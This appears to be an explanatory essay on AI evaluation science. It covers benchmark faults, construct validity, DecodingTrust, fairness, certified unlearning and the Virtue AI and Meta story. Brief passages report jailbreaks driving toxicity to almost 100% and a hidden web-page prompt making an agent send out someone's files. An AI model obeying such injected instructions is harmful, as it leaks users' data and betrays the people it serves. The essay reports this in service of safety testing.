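Real benchmarks can contain faulty questions, which can change how models rank. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite a revision of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in which about 5% of the questions were found to be invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before the revision and in second place after it.

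Their method for finding such questions checks each one against the one-ability assumption. If a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, the Rasch model follows mathematically. Models that get one question right should then tend to get the others right, so any two questions should correlate positively. A question that strong models miss and weak models answer correctly breaks this pattern. The researchers calculated each question's average correlation with the rest and sent the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests.

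On the benchmark with the highest rate, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. On GSM8K, they found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed. One asked for the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored higher because they hadn't noticed the stereotype they were supposed to avoid.

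The 84% is the highest of nine rates, and it doesn't measure how many faults the method misses. A hit rate also means less where faults are common. The researchers had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and humans checked its judgments. About 30 questions were invalid, mostly because of the grader. Fifty questions picked at random from a similar set would include about 15 invalid ones.

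The method also needs a varied group of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. A good question can look faulty if it tests a different skill from the rest, so a person has to make the final decision.

### What a score is evidence for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. A benchmark can lack it even if none of its questions are faulty. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, with Koyejo as a senior author, approach construct validity by starting from the claim somebody wants to make.

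If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it would take only a modest amount of further evidence to settle the claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions. That claim concerns a criterion, something one can measure directly. The model's Olympiad score gives much less support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because this kind of reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that one can only approach through indirect signs.

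To use the framework, an evaluator considers whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it goes beyond the property measured, and whether the argument for it relies on an abstract ability as an intermediate step. The answers determine what evidence is needed. For "mathematical reasoning", this includes evidence that the problems cover the relevant kinds of reasoning, that scores agree with other tests of it, and that they hold up in other settings. Under this approach, a weak test of reasoning can still be a good test of something narrower.

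Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts this approach but finds a further gap. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm shows that its lawyers catch errors in memos drafted with a search tool. Both results may be sound, but together they don't show that the model is safe for the firm to use, because they concern different systems doing different tasks. The framework can include a check that the systems and tasks match, but only if someone thinks to add it.

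In the largest test of these ideas, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Koyejo, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models barely differed from the middle one and four with unreliable scoring, leaving 48 for analysis. They grouped these by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they rank the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Benchmarks for the same concept should correlate strongly, and more strongly than benchmarks for different concepts.

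Safety benchmarks often failed the first requirement. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often near zero or negative for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias. Some benchmarks correlated better with tests of something else. Rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, correlated at 0.57 with those on a test of matching database entries, and rankings on a multiple-choice refusal test correlated at 0.50 with those on law school admission questions.

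The researchers then used IRT to check individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they measured how much better they could predict held-out answers by giving every model two abilities, one per benchmark, instead of a shared one:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
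| Same capability concept (all) | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept (all) | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A knowledge test and a reasoning test are no easier to tell apart than two reasoning tests. As expected, though, models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal (declining harmless requests), and vice versa.

Knowledge and reasoning scores may rise together because both rise with model size, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters among the open models in this study. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among children aged 5 to 15 because both rise with age. The correlation therefore doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in a language model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor, and suggest doing so in future work. They also warn that weak correlations among safety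 tests don't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several different things. The IRT check is also limited here because it assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability.

Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match, or free answers graded by a language model) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Some of the correlation between benchmarks for the same concept may therefore come from grading answers the same way.

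The clearest case of a misleading label is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same error. Ignoring signs, BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). For a fairness score from DecodingTrust, the corresponding gap was 0.14, with knowledge benchmarks in place of reasoning ones. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

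## Risk testing, Virtue AI, Meta and public positions

Koyejo had himself helped to write one of the benchmarks in the 2026 study, DecodingTrust. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 19 authors, including Bo Li and Dawn Song, who later founded a company with Koyejo. It compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in their versions of March 2023, on eight dimensions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

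| Dimension | What a good score requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Not writing hateful or abusive text | 47 | 41 |
| Stereotype bias | Not agreeing with stereotypes | 87 | 77 |
| Adversarial robustness | Right answers on text altered to mislead | 57 | 64 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unfamiliar styles and topics | 74 | 88 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Resisting misleading examples in the prompt | 81 | 78 |
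| Privacy | Not revealing personal data | 70 | 66 |
| Machine ethics | Recognising immoral acts | 86 | 77 |
| Fairness | Similar predictions across groups | 78 | 64 |

GPT-4 was the more capable model, but it averaged 69 against 72 for GPT-3.5. These averages weight all eight dimensions equally. GPT-4 leads on only two, and weighting those two more than about 2.2 times as heavily as the others would put it first.

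GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy of the two on standard benchmarks, but it did worse than the other model when the prompt contained a jailbreak, an instruction designed to bypass a model's safety training. The authors suggest this may be because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

With ordinary prompts, both models had a "toxicity probability" below 32%, and jailbreaks raised it to almost 100%. This metric is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, so "almost 100%" doesn't mean that nearly every answer was toxic. If every attempt carried the same risk, a score of 32% would mean that about 1.5% of answers were toxic, and a score of 99% would mean about 17%.

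Researchers tested privacy by asking the models for email addresses from the Enron collection, a public set of messages from the bankrupt energy company. Accuracy could be 100 times higher when the prompt supplied the part of the address after the @ sign. Some of that gain may come from guessing, since many employers build addresses from people's names.

No single test has replaced DecodingTrust. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language technology, describes both it and TrustLLM as snapshots of a single point in time. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, covers more than a dozen models and adds truthfulness, transparency and accountability. Testing has also moved towards agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. *Why Virtue AI?* (2026), Zheng's profile of Bo Li for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes newer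 tests in which a model gets a goal, a context and tools, and testers watch what it does. A prompt hidden in a web page might make an agent send out somebody's files, whereas it might make a chatbot write something offensive.

### When fair treatment means noticing a difference

Many fairness tests, including parts of DecodingTrust, reward a model for treating groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this standard is sometimes wrong. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about whether it applies to them misinforms one group. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, because the first insult draws on an existing prejudice.

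The paper separates three kinds of benchmark. Descriptive benchmarks test knowledge of facts, such as what the law requires. Normative benchmarks test judgments about what ought to happen. Correlation benchmarks measure associations, such as whether a model tends to write "she" after "nurse". The distinction matters when fixing a bad result, because better information can correct a factual error about the military draft but can't settle whether a university should consider race in admissions.

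The researchers built four descriptive and four normative sets of questions, with about 2,000 questions in each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half, so a model can't do well by always or never distinguishing between the groups.

Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction in which the model identifies the right one. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Suppose a model finds the right difference in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and invents a difference in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 out of 800, or 75%. A model that always answers "no difference" gets half of all the questions right but has a difference awareness of zero.

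Wang and colleagues tested ten models, two each from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some that were nearly perfect on existing fairness tests did poorly on the new one. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness, so this problem may not go away as models improve. Telling a model to avoid bias could also make it worse at recognising differences that matter. This would make sense if models have learned that being unbiased means giving everyone the same answer.

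The descriptive half of the benchmark seems more solid than the normative half. The normative half covers affirmative action and cultural appropriation, on which reasonable people disagree, so a low score there may only mean that the model's answers differ from the views of whoever wrote the answer key. The benchmark keeps the two halves separate, so a reader can accept the factual results and still dispute the normative ones.

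### Removing data with a guarantee

Privacy, another of DecodingTrust's dimensions, is harder to protect once a model has been trained. If a patient asks a hospital to delete her records, a model trained on them may still carry traces. Retraining from scratch without her data would remove them, but it would be expensive. Machine unlearning methods aim to do this more cheaply, and *certified* unlearning guarantees a mathematical limit on how much influence the data can still have.

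*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), which Koyejo co-wrote, gives such a limit for neural networks. The guarantee compares two models. One learned from the patient's records and then went through unlearning. The other never saw the records but went through the same final procedure. For any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome after unlearning) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the records) + δ

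and the same holds with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, an outcome that had a 1% chance without the patient's records has at most about a 2.7% chance after unlearning. Nobody who inspects the model can then be very sure that her records were ever in it.

One version of the method works like this:

1. Scale down the model's parameters if their overall size exceeds a fixed limit.
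2. Calculate a training update from the data that is to stay, and cap its size.
3. Apply the update, shrink the parameters slightly and add random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is enough for the chosen ε and δ.

The limit in step 1 ensures that the two models start within a known distance of each other, however much the deleted records had changed one of them. Capping the updates stops the models from drifting far apart again, shrinking the parameters pulls them closer, and adding noise hides the remaining gap. Ordinary training on the retained data can follow without weakening the guarantee because it never uses the deleted records.

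Adding all the noise at once would usually wreck the model. Suppose the parameters' overall size is limited to 1, so the two models can start up to 2 apart. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a standard formula from differential privacy (the theory behind this kind of guarantee) prescribes noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 on every parameter. In a network with a million parameters, the overall size of the noise would be nearly 10,000 times that limit. Adding the noise over many steps, with training in between, gives the network a chance to keep working.

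Many earlier certified methods suited only simple models such as logistic regression, whose training error has a single lowest point. Others required a smooth loss function, which excludes many common networks. Koloskova and colleagues' method requires neither condition, and they report that it outperformed existing certified methods in their experiments.

Loss of accuracy is still the main weakness of certified unlearning. A follow-up, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), proposes adding the noise to one part of the parameter space at a time. The guarantee also covers only the records listed for deletion, so the model can still learn from a copy of the patient's notes elsewhere in the retained data.

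### Virtue AI

Li, Song, Koyejo and the computer scientist Carlos Guestrin founded Virtue AI in 2024 to sell this sort of testing and protection to companies. *Virtue AI*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, lists Li as chief executive, Guestrin as chief scientist, Song as a board director and Koyejo as "Chief Responsible AI Officer", but does not describe what Koyejo did in that job.

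In April 2025 Virtue AI announced $30 million from two funding rounds. Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst led the investment, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Virtue AI Secures $30M to Reinvent Generative AI Security*. Other backers included Prosperity7, a fund owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco. The article names Uber and the workplace search company Glean as customers.

Virtue AI's VirtueRed does automated red teaming, which means testing a system for harmful or insecure behaviour before others find it. VirtueGuard provides guardrails, which are filters that check a system's inputs and outputs while people are using it. VirtueAgent is meant to read a company's policies and the relevant regulations and set the safety rules accordingly. According to Zheng, customers also wanted logs and records they could show an auditor, and the agent product checks which tools and data an AI agent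 may use.

The company said that VirtueRed covers more than 320 types of attack and risk, and that VirtueGuard is 30 times faster than conventional systems with "up to 50% better safety performance". These are marketing claims, and Enterprise Security Tech gives no baseline, test set or margin of error for them. It is also unclear what "50% better" measures, though it could mean that the filter misses half as many attacks.

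A filter's catch rate also means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Zheng lists false alarms and delay among the things Virtue AI measures, but gives no figures.

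### Meta

In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team for Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. The terms were not public. Guestrin was not among the founders named.

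Zheng reports that Meta was already a Virtue AI customer and that other companies had shown interest in buying the start-up. Zheng describes the deal as closer to acquiring a team than a business. Meta was developing personal agents to act for its users, and Li's team had experience testing and restraining such systems. The profile is sympathetic to Li and contains little about Koyejo, whose position in a research lab suggests that his job is different from the security work.

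The arrangement lasted a little over three months. On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the company remained focused on AI safety. The explanation for the split is vague and comes only from Meta. Jeon (2026) names Koyejo among the June hires in a report on the dismissals for the South Korean outlet iNews24. Koyejo therefore probably left with the others, though Meta's statement, as reported, covers the group and doesn't confirm each person's departure.

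Public reports do not cover what has happened to Virtue AI since, including whether it still serves its customers or whether its founders have returned.

They also don't explain how Koyejo combined his jobs at Meta and Stanford. TIME still described him as director of the STAIR lab in late August, two months after the hiring, so he seems to have held both posts at once. The lab tests Meta's models, among others, so this is a closer tie than the research funding it receives from other AI companies. It would be useful to know what rules applied, particularly to any study that ranked Meta's models against a competitor's.

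### What Koyejo wants from evaluation and policy

Koyejo's clearest recent statement is about the gap between a system's benchmark score and its performance in real use. He told TIME that a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting "and get an answer with an error bar". He compared this with clinical trials, which use biomarkers "with known predictive validity", meaning researchers know how well a measurement such as blood pressure predicts patients' later health.

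The error bar he has in mind is harder to get than the usual one. A model that answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. Asking more questions shrinks that margin, but it applies only to questions of the same kind. If ten hospitals had tried the model, and the gap between its benchmark score and its local accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the forecast for an eleventh hospital would have a margin of about 24 points. More benchmark questions would hardly reduce it. That would require results from more hospitals or an explanation of why they differ.

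Koyejo also said that "every other field that certifies anything" has this kind of knowledge, which overstates what other fields know. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. On balance, the example still supports his case, because medicine found the mistake by testing whether suppressing irregular heartbeats reduced deaths.

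*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern. Koyejo is one of its ten authors, who include researchers at AI companies, so the position is a joint one. The authors write that fixed benchmarks have validity problems and that one-off audits are hard to scale. Drawing on the history of safety testing in transport, aerospace and medicines, they call for metrics that reflect real-world performance, repeated revision of those metrics, and institutions to maintain them. Cars are a helpful comparison because crash tests can be checked against real crashes, and regulators can change a test that predicts them badly.

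Koyejo also co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in Science. The article recommends that governments base AI policy on scientific understanding rather than hype, and use policy to produce better evidence. Its proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring more disclosure about safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

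In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the main objection, which is that waiting for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence while the harm continued, and that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Companies hold much of the relevant information about AI, so a rule of "no regulation without evidence" would reward them for withholding it.

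Bommasani and colleagues offer a reply in the second half of their proposal, where they argue that governments should act now to get the evidence. Governments can require companies to report serious incidents without first proving how dangerous the models are. Casper and colleagues want much the same thing and also give priority to rules that help people find and study risks, so the two sides are closer than the slogan "evidence-based policy" suggests.

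I think the reply works for cheap measures like reporting, and less well for expensive ones.

A government may have to decide whether to block a model's release before all the evidence is available, and neither side offers a rule for how much evidence is enough.

*Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* (Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief Koyejo wrote with nine co-authors, sets out considerations for the Congressional Black Caucus, the group of Black members of the US Congress. It discusses generative AI, health care and education, including possible benefits and the danger of widening racial inequality. The subject is close to Koyejo's work as president of Black in AI.

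Koyejo says he has briefed members of Congress and that the lab's work on measurement was "cited in the 2024 Economic Report of the President", an annual report by the White House's economic advisers. Another biography on the same page says the work "influenced" the report. A citation shows that the advisers used the research but doesn't show that it changed any policy, so "cited" is the safer wording.
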